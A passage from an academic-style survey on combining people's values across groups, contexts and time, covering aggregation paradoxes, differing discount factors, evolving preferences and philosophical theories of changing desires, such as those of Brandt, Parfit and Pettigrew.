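One of the 45 Dutch groups is large and the rest are much smaller, often with a single member, so they do not amount to 45 factions. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the division into eight groups, which gives participants nearly the same range of utilities as the division into 45. The eight groups rank the policies very differently. Becoming a major energy supplier, the least popular policy overall, comes first in two groups and last in another. A council would need to know how many people are in those two groups before giving this result much weight.

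When the countries are divided into two groups, one contains Italy, Portugal and most of Eastern Europe and leans towards religiosity, while the other is mainly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that the religious group judges divorce and same-sex parenthood more favourably. They probably swapped the two groups' interpretations, because in the national data the scores are clearly negative for Georgia and positive for Denmark, France and the Netherlands.

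In both applications, people's utilities were generally higher with several agreements than with the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues at *p* = 1 or *p* = ∞. This is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because smaller groups can almost always agree on something closer to their members' views, and with one person per group the fit would be perfect. The utility measure also penalises squared distances, which the new method minimises and *p* = 1 does not. A comparison with *p* = 2 would be fairer, and testing the method on answers it had not used would help show whether the groups are real.

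### One decision for several groups

Many decisions need one answer. A participatory budget has to end with one list of projects, and a country can't have a different law on emergency powers for each group. If a council has to combine the groups' agreements into one, it again has to choose *p* and the weighting.

Suppose a group of 600 people gives safety a weight of 0.2, a group of 150 gives it 0.6 and a group of 50 gives it 0.9. Averaging the groups by size gives 0.32, and counting them equally gives 0.57. If slightly tighter bounds split the smallest group into two groups of 25 that still give safety 0.9, counting the groups equally gives 0.65, although nobody has changed their mind. Counting by size avoids this, but the average is the same as if the council had never formed groups.

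Several agreements can still help with a single decision. The council can look for a policy that every group finds acceptable, even if it is nobody's favourite. It can also see which group a decision would overrule and how strongly that group objects, which an average would hide. Some decisions do not have to be the same for everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different energy policies for different parts of the municipality, which would work only if people in the same group tend to live near one another.

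### When members' values shift

The method adjusts the working copies during the calculation only to find an agreement. Each person's original value system stays fixed, so these adjustments do not represent people changing their values. If people's values do change later, someone has to run the method again with new data.

A shift that affects everyone equally may leave the groups mostly unchanged. If an outbreak raises everyone's weight on safety by 0.2 and lowers their weight on freedom by the same amount, the distances between people stay the same, but the values each group agrees on shift. If the outbreak affects only some people, they may leave their groups, and a group can split if it loses the only person connecting some of its members. Fear may also make people less willing to compromise, which would change the bounds as well as the values.

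Noise can move people between groups too. In the kidney experiment by Boerstler and colleagues, two models of the same person's priorities, based on answers from different days, agreed only a little more often than models of two different people. If a person's answers vary from day to day nearly as much as they differ from other people's, many members would end up in another group if they answered again the next day. A researcher could check this by questioning some participants twice within a week and counting how many are grouped with the same people both times. If few are, the council should not design a policy for each group.

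Even groups that pass this check may reflect circumstances instead of lasting differences between people. If half the million people answered before the outbreak and half after it, the method would sort them into two groups by interview date. Repeating each interview within a week of the first would confirm both groups, even though their members would have agreed completely if the researcher had interviewed them all in the same week.

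## Combining across people and across contexts or times

The methods for finding a consensus start from one value system per person. If people's values shift, a researcher instead has a table of value systems, with a row for each person and a column for each context or date, and has to combine them across both rows and columns. The order of these two steps can change the result.

Suppose three residents say whether they put freedom or safety first in three contexts:

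| | Ordinary times | Crime wave | Epidemic | Most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | Freedom | Freedom | Safety | Freedom |
| Emil | Freedom | Safety | Freedom | Freedom |
| Freya | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Majority | Freedom | Safety | Safety | ? |

If a council first finds the value each resident puts first most often, freedom wins by two residents to one. If it first takes a majority within each context, safety wins by two contexts to one. Both procedures apply majority rule to the same nine answers. Their results differ because majority rule ignores margins. Dina's two-to-one split counts as much as Freya's three-to-none.

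In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2014) describes the same pattern in elections, where it is called the Ostrogorski paradox. The contexts correspond to issues and the two values to parties, and each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues. The freedom party wins the election, although most voters side with the safety party on two of the three issues.

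A value can win in every context and still lose if the council first combines each person's answers across contexts. Suppose two of five residents put safety first in all three contexts. The other three each put safety first in only one context, a different one for each, and freedom first in the other two. Safety then wins three votes to two in every context, but three of the five residents usually put freedom first. If the council follows the majority in each context, those three residents are on the losing side in two of the three contexts. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses this example to illustrate Anscombe's paradox.

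Under an older result, Wagner's rule of three-fourths, Anscombe's paradox is impossible if the winning answers have an average majority of at least 75 per cent. This is because the paradox requires more than half the residents to be on the losing side in more than half the contexts, which puts more than a quarter of all the answers on the losing side. In the example, the average majority is 60 per cent. Baharav and colleagues extend the rule to people who consider some issues more important than others, with suitably weighted majorities.

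Grandi traces such paradoxes to the conditions that link a person's answers. If every member's answers satisfy a condition that links only two answers, the majority's answers satisfy it too, because any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. But the condition "a person's overall priority is the one they hold in at least two of three contexts" links three answers at a time. Three majorities may have no member in common, so the majority's answers can violate this condition even when every member's answers satisfy it.

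The council can avoid the conflict if its ranking can vary by context. If it puts freedom first in ordinary times and safety first in a crime wave or an epidemic, it matches the answers of Dina, Emil and Freya in two of the three contexts each. If each of them prefers whichever combination of rankings matches their own answers in more contexts, no other combination would beat this one in a majority vote.

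### Averages, gaps and midpoints

Averaging gives the same result in either order if the table is complete. If freedom counts as 1 and safety as 0, Dina and Emil each average 2/3 and Freya averages 0, so the average across the three people is 4/9. The contexts average 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which also gives 4/9. Both orders amount to adding up the nine numbers and dividing by nine. Majority rule, in effect, rounds 2/3 up to 1 and 1/3 down to 0 before the second step.

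Few people answer in every context, and the missing answers can make the result depend on the order of averaging. Suppose Dina rates the importance of safety 2 out of 10 in a quiet month and 8 in an outbreak, while Emil answers only in the outbreak and also says 8. Averaging each person's answers first gives 5 for Dina and 8 for Emil, so the overall average is 6.5. Averaging within each context first gives 2 for the quiet month and 8 for the outbreak, so the overall average is 5.

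Combining each person's answers first amounts to assuming that Emil would also have said 8 in the quiet month, while combining within contexts first assumes that he would have said 2, as Dina did. A researcher should therefore choose the order based on whether people's answers depend more on who they are or on the context. Filling in Emil's missing answer explicitly is better still, because other people can then see the guess.

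Midpoints depend on the order even when the table is complete. Suppose three people rate a value in two contexts, and the researcher always takes the midpoint of the highest and lowest numbers, as in the consensus at *p* = ∞:

| | First context | Second context | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Emil | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freya | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Midpoint | 5 | 5 | ? |

Combining each person's answers first gives 2.5, halfway between 0 and 5. Combining within each context first gives 5. Medians differ even more between the two orders, giving 5 in one and 0 in the other, if the median of two numbers is their midpoint. The mean is 3.3 in both orders.

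Averages across contexts also require a shared scale. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) discusses a choice between two options for five kindergarten children. One option gives four children 1,001 toys each instead of 1,000, but lets the fifth die of an illness that the other option would cure. If a researcher rescales each child's utilities so that the worse option for that child is 0 and the better one is 1, the option with extra toys wins by four to one. If the scale also covers outcomes that are not currently available, such as the death of any of the other four children, an extra toy counts for almost nothing and the cure wins.

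As with Amber's ratings in January and March, rescaling once across all the contexts preserves real differences in how much is at stake, which rescaling each context separately would erase.

### Rankings that respect both people and contexts

A 2015 theorem by Philippe Mongin and Marcus Pivato shows that few rules can treat people and contexts consistently. Mongin (2017), in *Bayesian Decision Theory and Stochastic Independence*, explains it with the example of a farmer who is uncertain about both the weather and the demand for corn. The mathematics is the same if people and contexts replace the weather and demand.

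Each entry in the table now measures how well off one person is in one context. The rule ranks whole tables, prefers higher entries to lower ones and does not jump when entries change slightly. It also meets two conditions:

1. If two tables differ only in one person's row, their order depends only on that row, and the rule compares rows in the same way for everyone.
2. If two tables differ only in one context's column, their order depends only on that column, and the rule compares columns in the same way for every context.

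Mongin and Pivato prove that any such rule ranks tables by

sum over people *i* and contexts *c* of [*p*ᵢ × *q*_c × *u*(entry for *i* in *c*)],

where *p*ᵢ is a positive weight for each person, *q*_c is a positive weight for each context, and *u* is one increasing function for all the entries. Because this is a sum, adding up people or contexts first makes no difference.

The function *u* can give priority to raising low entries, but with equal weights the formula gives the same score whether or not the low entries all belong to one person. Suppose we can give one unit of utility to either of Diamond's twins in summer and another in winter. Giving both units to the same twin scores the same as giving one to each.

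Anyone who thinks taking turns is fairer has to reject one of the conditions. The second is the natural one to give up, because who should get the unit in winter may depend on who had it in summer. A rule that adds up each twin's seasons and then favours the twin with less would recommend taking turns. If the rule instead identified the worse-off twin within each season and then added up the seasons, the two plans would come out equal, because one twin has nothing in each season under both. The choice of which step comes first is therefore partly a moral choice about whether a good season can compensate the same person for a bad one.

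The first condition also implies that everyone gives the contexts the same relative importance. A nurse may care more than other people about what happens in an epidemic, and the theorem does not cover a rule that respects this difference. Economists have studied this problem most closely when the contexts are dates, because some people care much more about the near future than others do.

### Patient and impatient people

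A *discount factor* measures how much a person values a benefit one period later compared with the same benefit now. For someone with a factor of 0.5, the value halves with each period of delay. Suppose one resident has a factor of 0.5 and another has 0.9, and they must choose between 10 units of utility each at one date and 13 units each a period later. The impatient resident always prefers the 10, because the 13 is worth only half as much after another period of waiting, or 6.5. The patient resident always prefers the 13. Neither ever changes their mind, but the average of their valuations does:

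| Periods until the 10 | Average value of the 10 | Average value of the 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 |
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.56 |

If the 10 is five periods away, the pair plans to wait for the 13, but when the date comes, it prefers to take the 10. The pair initially plans to wait because a unit of benefit five periods away is worth only 0.03 to the impatient resident and 0.59 to the patient one, so the patient resident's preference determines the plan.

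Jackson and Yariv prove in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011; journal version 2015) that the problem extends beyond sums. If people have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and gives weight to people with different factors is inconsistent over time.

Their proof relies on the fact that a consistent group must apply a single discount factor. If that factor differs from every member's own, the group will sometimes reject a plan that all its members want. Suppose the two residents compromise on 0.7, and a plan offers each of them 47 more units now, 140 fewer next period and 100 more the period after. The plan is worth 47 − 70 + 25 = 2 to the impatient resident and 47 − 126 + 81 = 2 to the patient one, but 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 at the compromise factor. The impatient resident accepts the plan mainly for the early gain and the patient one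 mainly for the late gain, but at 0.7 the two gains together don't make up for the loss in between. The group can avoid such cases only by adopting one member's factor, and the rest of the proof shows that it must then ignore people with other factors.

Majority voting does not solve the problem, because it may not select the plan preferred by the person with the median discount factor. Jackson and Yariv give an example with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 in which majority votes on three plans form a cycle. The theorem needs at least three periods, because with only two the residents could use the average factor without overruling a unanimous preference.

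The result also affects estimation, because a researcher who fits one set of preferences to a mixed population may again get an estimate that describes no one in it. The researcher may conclude that people are inconsistent, preferring the sooner reward only when it is close, even if every individual is consistent.

People can discount the future at very different rates. Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024), in *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, cite a 2001 survey by Martin Weitzman in which economists' discount rates for long-term projects averaged 3.96 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points. A benefit of one million euros in a hundred years is worth about €360,000 today at a rate one standard deviation below the average, and about €1,300 at one standard deviation above it. Dong-Xuan and Bich propose a cautious rule that evaluates a project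 at every rate, adds a penalty to the results for less plausible rates so that they matter less, and uses the lowest total. They acknowledge this rule is also inconsistent over time.

### Can a group keep to its plans?

In a reply to Jackson and Yariv, Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that a group can be consistent without a dictator. They distinguish three properties:

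- *Stationarity*: the group's present ranking of two plans stays the same if both plans start a period later.
- *Time invariance*: the group ranks future plans in the same way whatever the date.
- *Time consistency*: if the group prefers a plan now, it will still prefer to continue with that plan later.

Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. Jackson and Yariv show that a group that takes its members' different discount factors into account cannot be stationary, so if it is time-invariant, it must be time-inconsistent. When the group's utility is a sum of its members' utilities, time invariance means that each member's weight never changes.

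A group that adds up utilities can keep to its plans only if, every period, it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two residents start with equal weights, after five periods the impatient one has about 5 per cent and the patient one about 95 per cent. When the 10 becomes available, the group values it at 10 and the later 13 at 11.4, so the residents wait as planned, but the impatient one has almost no influence left.

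Whether the shrinking weight is fair depends on what the weights are for. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ada spends her share quickly and Bertha saves hers. If a planner gave them equal weight again ten years later, ignoring what each had already spent, the planner would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already had her share. With the shrinking weight, the planner divides the inheritance once for the whole period, so this transfer doesn't happen.

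The argument is weaker for a country that discovers oil and must decide each generation how much to extract. The people who vote in fifty years will not be the ones who enjoyed the early spending. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh, so the country may well abandon its earlier plans. They predict this without claiming that it would be right.

The experimental evidence does not show whether groups are inconsistent in practice. Jackson and Yariv asked people to choose payments for others whose discount factors differed, using coloured tokens to represent different periods. Three quarters of these planners favoured early payments more strongly when they were immediate, and under 2 per cent were consistent by Jackson and Yariv's definition. But Millner and Heal point out that the planners chose only once and could not revise their plans, so the experiment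 tested only stationarity. They also cite a study of household spending by Adams and others, which rejected a single discount factor for each household but fitted much of the behaviour with weights that change over time.

### When a decision changes what people prefer

So far, the columns of the table have been fixed in advance. But a group's decision can change what its members prefer next, so each choice can help determine the next column.

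Parkes and Procaccia (2013), in *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences*, use the example of MoveOn, an online advocacy group with over five million members. When the group campaigns for a cause, its members' views change, which affects which cause it should take up next. Parkes and Procaccia model this as a *Markov decision process*, which has four parts:

1. The *state* is everyone's current ranking of the options.
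2. The *action* is the option the group chooses.
3. The *transition probabilities* describe how likely each new set of rankings is, given the current rankings and the choice.
4. The *reward* is a number for how good the choice is in that state, such as 1 if the option beats every other by majority vote and 0 if it doesn't.

A *policy* specifies a choice for every state, so it works like a voting rule. The best policy has the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted.

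Such models quickly become very large. With three causes there are six possible rankings, so a group of ten has 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible states. If all ten members change their minds in the same way, and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which view, it is enough to track how many members hold each ranking, which leaves 3,003 states. Parkes and Procaccia use this simplification to find the best policy for large groups, but they do not show how to estimate the transition probabilities.

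Kulkarni and Neth replace the rankings with utilities and make the reward depend on their sum. Parkes and Procaccia hold that when everyone currently prefers one option to another, the group should never choose the less preferred one, and they look for the best policy that obeys this constraint. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the constraint may suit a series of votes, but a policy for long-run welfare should sometimes break it.

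Suppose a town decides every summer whether to use its main square as a car park or an open-air pool. All residents have the same preferences, and the car park now gives them a total utility of 5 and the pool 4. After one summer with the pool, they would permanently rate it 9 and still rate the car park 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the car park for ever gives a total discounted utility of 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, while opening the pool gives 4 + 0.9 × 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 85. Maximising long-run utility therefore means opening the pool, although every resident prefers the car park this summer. Under Parkes and Procaccia's constraint, the town keeps the car park every year, and the residents never find out that they would enjoy the pool.

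This conclusion depends on predicting people's future preferences. If the town can go back to the car park after a disappointing summer, the pool is worth trying even if the chance that residents come to like it is only 3 per cent. If the town cannot go back and the pool might remain at 4, the chance has to be above 22 per cent. A council can observe that everyone prefers the car park, but it has to guess these probabilities, and officials who want a pool may guess too high. This risk is a practical reason to keep the constraint for decisions that are hard to reverse.

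Kulkarni and Neth's axioms do not determine the long-run policy either. They require the reward to rank the options in each state by total utility, but do not specify how rewards in one state compare with rewards in another. Suppose the reward equals total utility up to 5, and each unit of utility above 5 adds only 0.01. This reward ranks the car park and the pool in the same order as total utility does, both before and after the change. But it makes the pool worth 4 + 0.9 × 5.04 / (1 − 0.9) = 49.4, so the best policy is to keep the car park. Someone has to decide how much the later enjoyment counts compared with the present inconvenience.

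The dispute also depends on whether the residents' preferences cover one summer or several. They may prefer the car park for this summer but welcome a trial of the pool once they consider later summers. The council could ask them to vote on plans covering all those summers, and a unanimous vote for the trial would remove the conflict. If they understand that they would come to love the pool and still vote against it, overruling them is much harder to justify.

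Even a vote on plans would not always match the long-run policy. Kulkarni and Neth's planner uses one discount factor for everyone, so it can reject a plan that all residents want if they discount the future differently, as in the example with 47, −140 and 100. This can happen even if nobody's preferences change.

A higher total can also come from a change that residents would not welcome. The ratings might rise to 9 because people have discovered they enjoy swimming, or because the council has spent a year advertising the pool. The model gives both policies the same score unless the reward also depends on how the preferences changed.

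## Earlier, present and later values

The planner who would open the pool gives full weight to enjoyment that no resident wants yet. The question of whether preferences that nobody holds yet should count at all arises even for one person whose values have really changed. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, holds that we should judge whether someone acted prudently by that person's own concept of the good. But a person's values keep changing, so the same act may be prudent by the concept they hold at 60 and imprudent by the one they held at 20.

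Richard Brandt (1982), in *Two Concepts of Utility*, turns this into a sum. A father is choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle for his son's twentieth birthday. From the age of 6 to 18, the son wanted a bicycle with a strength of 10 and a lexicon not at all. At 19 he develops a passion for Greek, which raises the lexicon to 15 while the bicycle falls to 5. The passion will fade, leaving the lexicon at 1 and the bicycle still at 5. Suppose it fades when he turns 21 and he lives another 60 years. Adding up the strengths year by year gives:

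| Desires that count | Bicycle | Lexicon |
|---|---|---|
| This year's only | 5 | 15 |
| From the birthday onwards | 305 | 75 |
| From the age of 6 onwards | 440 | 90 |

The passion for Greek would have to last more than 17 years after the birthday before the lexicon won in the second row.

Philosophers in this debate mostly speak of desires. Some desires are preferences for one particular thing and others express lasting values, but the problem of which desires count, earlier, present or later, is the same for both kinds.

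### Brandt's argument

Brandt uses the example against the theory that people are better off the more their desires are satisfied. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On this theory, satisfying a desire means only that the desired thing happens, whether or not the person notices or still wants it.
2. People want the same thing more at some times than at others, and sometimes come to dislike it.
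3. So anyone who wants to maximise satisfaction needs a rule about which times count.
4. Every available rule is artificial or has consequences that are hard to accept.
5. So the theory offers nothing acceptable to maximise.

The fourth step raises most of the difficulties. Adding up desires over a whole life gives weight to what the son wanted at eight, and to years in which he thought of neither present. A desire theorist struggles to justify ignoring past desires, natural as that seems, because it is often still possible to bring about what someone wanted in the past, even though nobody can make a past year happier. In a case that Brandt takes from Derek Parfit and James Griffin, a sceptic spends most of his life wanting no priest to be called when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he feared he would, and asks for one. Some people feel uneasy about simply sending for the priest.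 Counting only the desires of a single moment is no better, because it ignores regret. A couple may badly want an expensive wedding and then wish for years that they had spent the money on something durable.

Brandt suggests maximising happiness instead. This approach counts each moment of happiness at the time the person feels it, so a change in their desires matters only through its effect on their happiness.

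The argument shows that choosing a row of the table requires a reason beyond the idea of satisfying desires. Desire satisfaction may still be coherent, since every row contains a definite number. A defender could restrict the theory to cases where desires are roughly stable, an option Brandt describes, but that would exclude the cases at issue here. Counting only what people would want if they were better informed doesn't help much either, because a fully informed person's desires can still change, as Heathwood (2006) points out in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*.

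### Present values

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that he wanted above all to be a poet when he was young, but has since changed his mind. Most people would say he now has no reason to write poems, and this is the best argument for counting only present values. A person has to act on considerations they accept, and they no longer accept an ideal they have given up.

Parfit adds that many past desires need no weight on any view, because they were "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Someone who wants to swim tomorrow usually wants it only if they still feel like swimming then. The young poet's wish had no such condition, since he wanted to write even if he later stopped feeling like it. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts that some desires are conditional in this way but doubts that many are. People who change their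 minds may keep the old desire in a weaker form.

Parfit's example is also a problem for those who think it irrational to neglect one's future. If they tell a young smoker that the timing of a desire can't matter, they have to explain why it matters for the poet.

Present values are a poor guide when they are about to disappear. In an example from Heathwood, someone wants pushpin (a simple children's game) today but will want poetry for the rest of their life. Giving them pushpin permanently does not make them better off. Most people care now about what they will want later, so following their present values would avoid this mistake, but someone who did not care would have no reason to avoid it.

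Another of Parfit's examples is a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and wants to give it to the peasants. Expecting his ideals to fade, he signs a document that only his wife can cancel, and makes her promise not to cancel it even if he later asks her to. A rule of following a person's present values supports his decision to sign when he is young and his request to cancel when he is middle-aged. The minister who wants a ranking made in a calm year to bind the country during an epidemic is asking for the same kind of commitment.

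### Values when the outcome occurs

Heathwood answers Brandt by counting a desire only if the person has it when the desired thing happens. Suppose a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week beforehand his taste changes to easy listening. Playing rock and roll would force on him something he no longer wants. The rule also favours poetry over pushpin, and the bicycle over the lexicon if the son keeps his present for life. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, cites Krister Bykvist's 2003 paper *The Moral Relevance of Past Preferences* for the further advantage that the rule avoids concluding that people benefit when a desire they have lost is fulfilled.

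But the strength of a desire at one moment can be a poor guide to its importance. An enraged driver may want to shout at another motorist more than he ever wants to finish his book. Mariqueo-Russell also objects to adding up satisfaction second by second, a method Heathwood has suggested elsewhere. By that method, a 90-minute football match would contain 5,400 satisfied desires, and reaching the summit of Everest only one. Mariqueo-Russell proposes using a desire's average strength over its lifetime and giving more weight to desires that last longer. This makes the book more important than the shouting, but it leaves open whether a long-held desire still counts after the person has dropped it.

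The rule faces a harder problem when the decision itself determines the later values. In Bykvist (2006), *Prudence for changing selves*, you know that if you marry, you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single, you will prefer being married. Suppose you would give these ratings:

| | Rating of married life | Rating of single life |
|---|---|---|
| If you marry | 4 | 7 |
| If you stay single | 9 | 6 |

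Suppose that whether you marry or stay single, you would prefer the other life. If your preferences determine which life is better, then whichever you choose will be worse. Bykvist argues that only how you feel about a life while leading it counts. You would rate marriage 4 while married and single life 6 while single, so on this view you should stay single, even though you will then wish you had married.

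This approach gives a lot of authority to people who have adapted to whatever happened. *The Desire Machine* describes an operation that makes people want everything that happens. Nothing frustrates them afterwards, and they sink into lethargy. If satisfaction at the time is all that matters, everyone should have the operation.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a more realistic case. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around 40. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not exchange that child for the healthy one she might have had. She can predict that she will be sincerely glad she had this child, but that gives her no reason not to wait.

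### Values over a whole life

Counting a person's desires from every period of life avoids letting those of one moment override the rest. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, defends a version of this approach in which a desire's weight is proportional to how long the person holds it, other things being equal. His test case is Simbad, a sailor who has always wanted a burial at sea. In the last week of his life, while fully competent, Simbad decides he wants to be buried beside his wife in the churchyard.

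If the longer-held wish counts for more, Simbad should be buried at sea. Bostrom points out other considerations that favour his last wish. Simbad may have wanted a fitting end all along and only lately understood what that was. His last wish may also be better informed, and most people want the right to change their minds until they die. If none of this applied, Bostrom would accept that burial at sea satisfies Simbad's desires as far as possible. That position is consistent, but it sets aside nearly every reason people have for respecting a last wish.

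An example from Rønnow-Rasmussen is more difficult because the person is still alive. Tom doesn't mind whether he sells the house he inherited from his parents. His sister once strongly opposed selling it, but now mildly favours it. If only strength matters, her old preference outweighs her new one, and Tom should keep the house. It seems wrong to frustrate someone today for the sake of what she used to want. A theory could give past preferences less weight, but Rønnow-Rasmussen finds no principle that would justify this unless only pleasure counts. Counting only pleasure would leave out too much, since parents want their children to be happy whether or not they ever hear about it.

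### A good that does not depend on values

One could conclude from Deborah and the desire machine that some things are better for people regardless of what they value before or after. A change of values would then change what a person pursues but not what is good for them. *The Desire Machine* partly accepts this view. It still counts satisfying desires as good for people, but gives more weight to a desire if its object is worth wanting. What is worth wanting may depend on who wants it. Dog food, for example, is a fitting thing for a dog to want, but not for its owner. The desires that the machine produces include approval of every injustice in the world, so satisfying them would do a person little good.

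A standard of what is worth wanting works well for ruling out bizarre desires, but much less well when both options are worthwhile. Pettigrew's Blandine wanted for years to play in a band, has lost all interest, and now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends ask her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Unless one of these lives is in fact better for her, she has only her own values to decide by, and they have changed. Public bodies would also have to agree on what is worth wanting before they could use such a standard, and disagreement about that is often why they wanted to estimate people's values.

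### Pettigrew's group of selves

Pettigrew came to the problem while deciding whether to adopt a child. Much about parenthood did not appeal to him, but he had watched friends become parents and begin to value time with their children more than time with their friends. He proposes that a person facing such a decision should treat their past, present and future selves as members of a group, and maximise a weighted average of those selves' utilities. This group utility has the form of Harsanyi's weighted sum, with selves in place of people.

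The person then calculates the expected group utility of each option, using their present beliefs about how likely each outcome is. An outcome must specify everything that any of the selves cares about. "Joining the police", for example, is too vague if it covers both a life in which the person's values change and one in which they do not.

The main example is Aneri, who can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She currently values conformity slightly more than self-direction. The conservation job suits her because it leaves some room for self-direction, and she would find police work frustrating. But people's values tend to adapt to their work. If she joins the police, she will probably come to value conformity more, and the job will then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones.

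To see how the weights matter, suppose that Aneri has had her present values for ten years and will work for another forty. She rates police work 4 now, but if she chose it, she would acquire new values at once and rate it 11. She rates conservation 10 and would still do so if she chose it.

| Years that count, each equally | Police | Conservation |
|---|---|---|
| The present only | 4 | 10 |
| The next forty | 11 | 10 |
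| The past ten and the next forty | 9.6 | 10 |

In the last row, the score for the police is (10 × 4 + 40 × 11) / 50. Counting the ten years behind her is enough to change the decision, and so is a little uncertainty about whether her values will adapt. Even if only the next forty years count, joining the police is the better choice only if there is at least an 86 per cent chance that her values will adapt, because otherwise she would spend forty years in a job she rates at 4.

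### Why an average, and with which weights

Pettigrew argues for averaging on the grounds that a compromise should not depart from the selves' values more than it has to. Suppose one self gives two outcomes 10 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 10. A compromise of 10 and 10 is a distance of 10 from each self, while the average, 5 and 5, is only about 7.1 from each. In general, with a suitable measure of distance, for any compromise that is not a weighted average, there is a weighted average that is closer to every self. Combining utilities also lets him avoid Arrow's theorem, which would apply if he had only the selves' rankings.

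The argument does not determine the weights or require them to be the same across decisions. Pettigrew considers giving more weight to selves that are closer in time or more similar to the present one. Parfit offers a reason for this. If shared memories, aims and character connect a person to their future selves, and these connections weaken over the decades, the person may care less about their distant selves. Pettigrew also thinks a person can owe something to their past selves, particularly when those selves made sacrifices that benefit the person now.

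Weights that depend on distance change as time passes. Fernando, another of Pettigrew's characters, can commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities and wants to, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. At 30, his charitable selves are near and count for most, but by 65 they are far in the past and count for less. If he could pay a fee to join the scheme and another to leave, he might pay both and end up where he began, but poorer. Some philosophers think this proves that such weights are irrational. Pettigrew replies that being open to such losses does not make a person irrational. Anyone who acts on their present values can lose money in the same way if those values change.

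It is less clear who sets the weights. If Aneri would later care more about her future as a police officer than she does now, her later self would choose different weights. Averaging the two sets would require a further set of weights, and so on. In practice the present self has to choose, which makes the theory look more like the present-values view. Pettigrew discusses a critic who says that Aneri's present utilities already include any concern she has for her other selves, so nothing needs to be added. He agrees that this would follow if utilities only summarized her choices. But he takes them to be real attitudes that come before her choices, so how much weight to give her other selves is a separate question from what she values.

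The selves' utilities also need a common scale, as in comparisons between people. Aneri's selves need a shared zero as well as a shared unit, because her police self exists only if she takes the police job. If that self's zero were two points higher, she would give the job 9 instead of 11, and conservation would win in every row. Pettigrew considers several ways to set the scale, including using outcomes that all the selves value equally as fixed points. Relief from severe pain might be one such outcome. A person probably shares more of these points with their later selves than with a stranger, but may share few after a change that affects everything they care about.

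### Values that nobody can foresee

The calculation assumes that Aneri can predict how she will value police work. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some decisions this is impossible. Pettigrew's *Nudging for changing selves* defines a *personally transformative experience* as one that changes a person's values. Paul is especially interested in those that also teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as becoming a parent. Before having a child, people do not know what being a parent will be like, so they can't say how much they would value it.

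Pettigrew answers by treating the unknown utility like any other unknown fact. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children, and seven in ten people like him come to rate parenthood at 12 and the others at 2. His expected rating is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9, which he can compare with his rating of a life without children. Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about strangers when they should consider their own hopes and feelings. Sarah Moss defends Paul differently, arguing that people should not base such a decision on probabilities they do not know to be right.

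Paul's objection about authenticity is weaker when a public body is deciding, since officials have to rely on statistics anyway. But the probabilities are still open to doubt, because the parents in the survey answer with the values that parenthood gave them, and those who chose to have children may have been the most likely to enjoy it.

### From one life to a population

Suppose a woman values achievement most in her twenties, benevolence in her forties and security in her sixties, while her neighbour values tradition most throughout. Counting each value system once would give her three votes and him one. A researcher who pools three rounds of a survey can give her this extra weight by accident if she answered every round and he answered only the last.

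Bostrom illustrates the problem with this using the example of painting a wall. Alice and Bob each live for two hours. Alice wants the wall yellow throughout, while Bob wants it blue for the first hour and green for the second. If each desire counts once, the three colours tie, even though yellow would give Alice everything she wanted and blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted. If Bob's taste had drifted gradually from blue to green, he would have had infinitely many slightly different desires and could have outvoted a thousand people who shared Alice's desire.

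Bostrom therefore counts minutes. Yellow gets 120, and blue and green get 60 each. People who change their minds still have influence. If two more people shared Bob's desires, blue and green would each get 180 and beat yellow.

One could also avoid the extra votes by giving each person a total weight of 1 and dividing it among the periods of their life. Because Alice and Bob live equally long, this method and counting minutes both choose yellow. The two methods can give different results when lives differ in length. Bostrom imagines Alice alongside 120 people who live for one minute each, one after another, and all want different colours. Counting minutes gives yellow a score of 120 and every other colour a score of 1. Counting people makes all 121 colours tie, although yellow would satisfy Alice for the whole two hours. However, people who die young have already lost a great deal, and counting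 minutes also gives them less say.

Among people alive today, much depends on which years count. Take two residents aged 30 and 70, and suppose that both became adults at 20 and will live to 80:

| Years that count | Weight of the 30-year-old | Weight of the 70-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| The present only | 1 | 1 |
| Adult years so far | 10 | 50 |
| Years still to come | 50 | 10 |
| All adult years | 60 | 60 |

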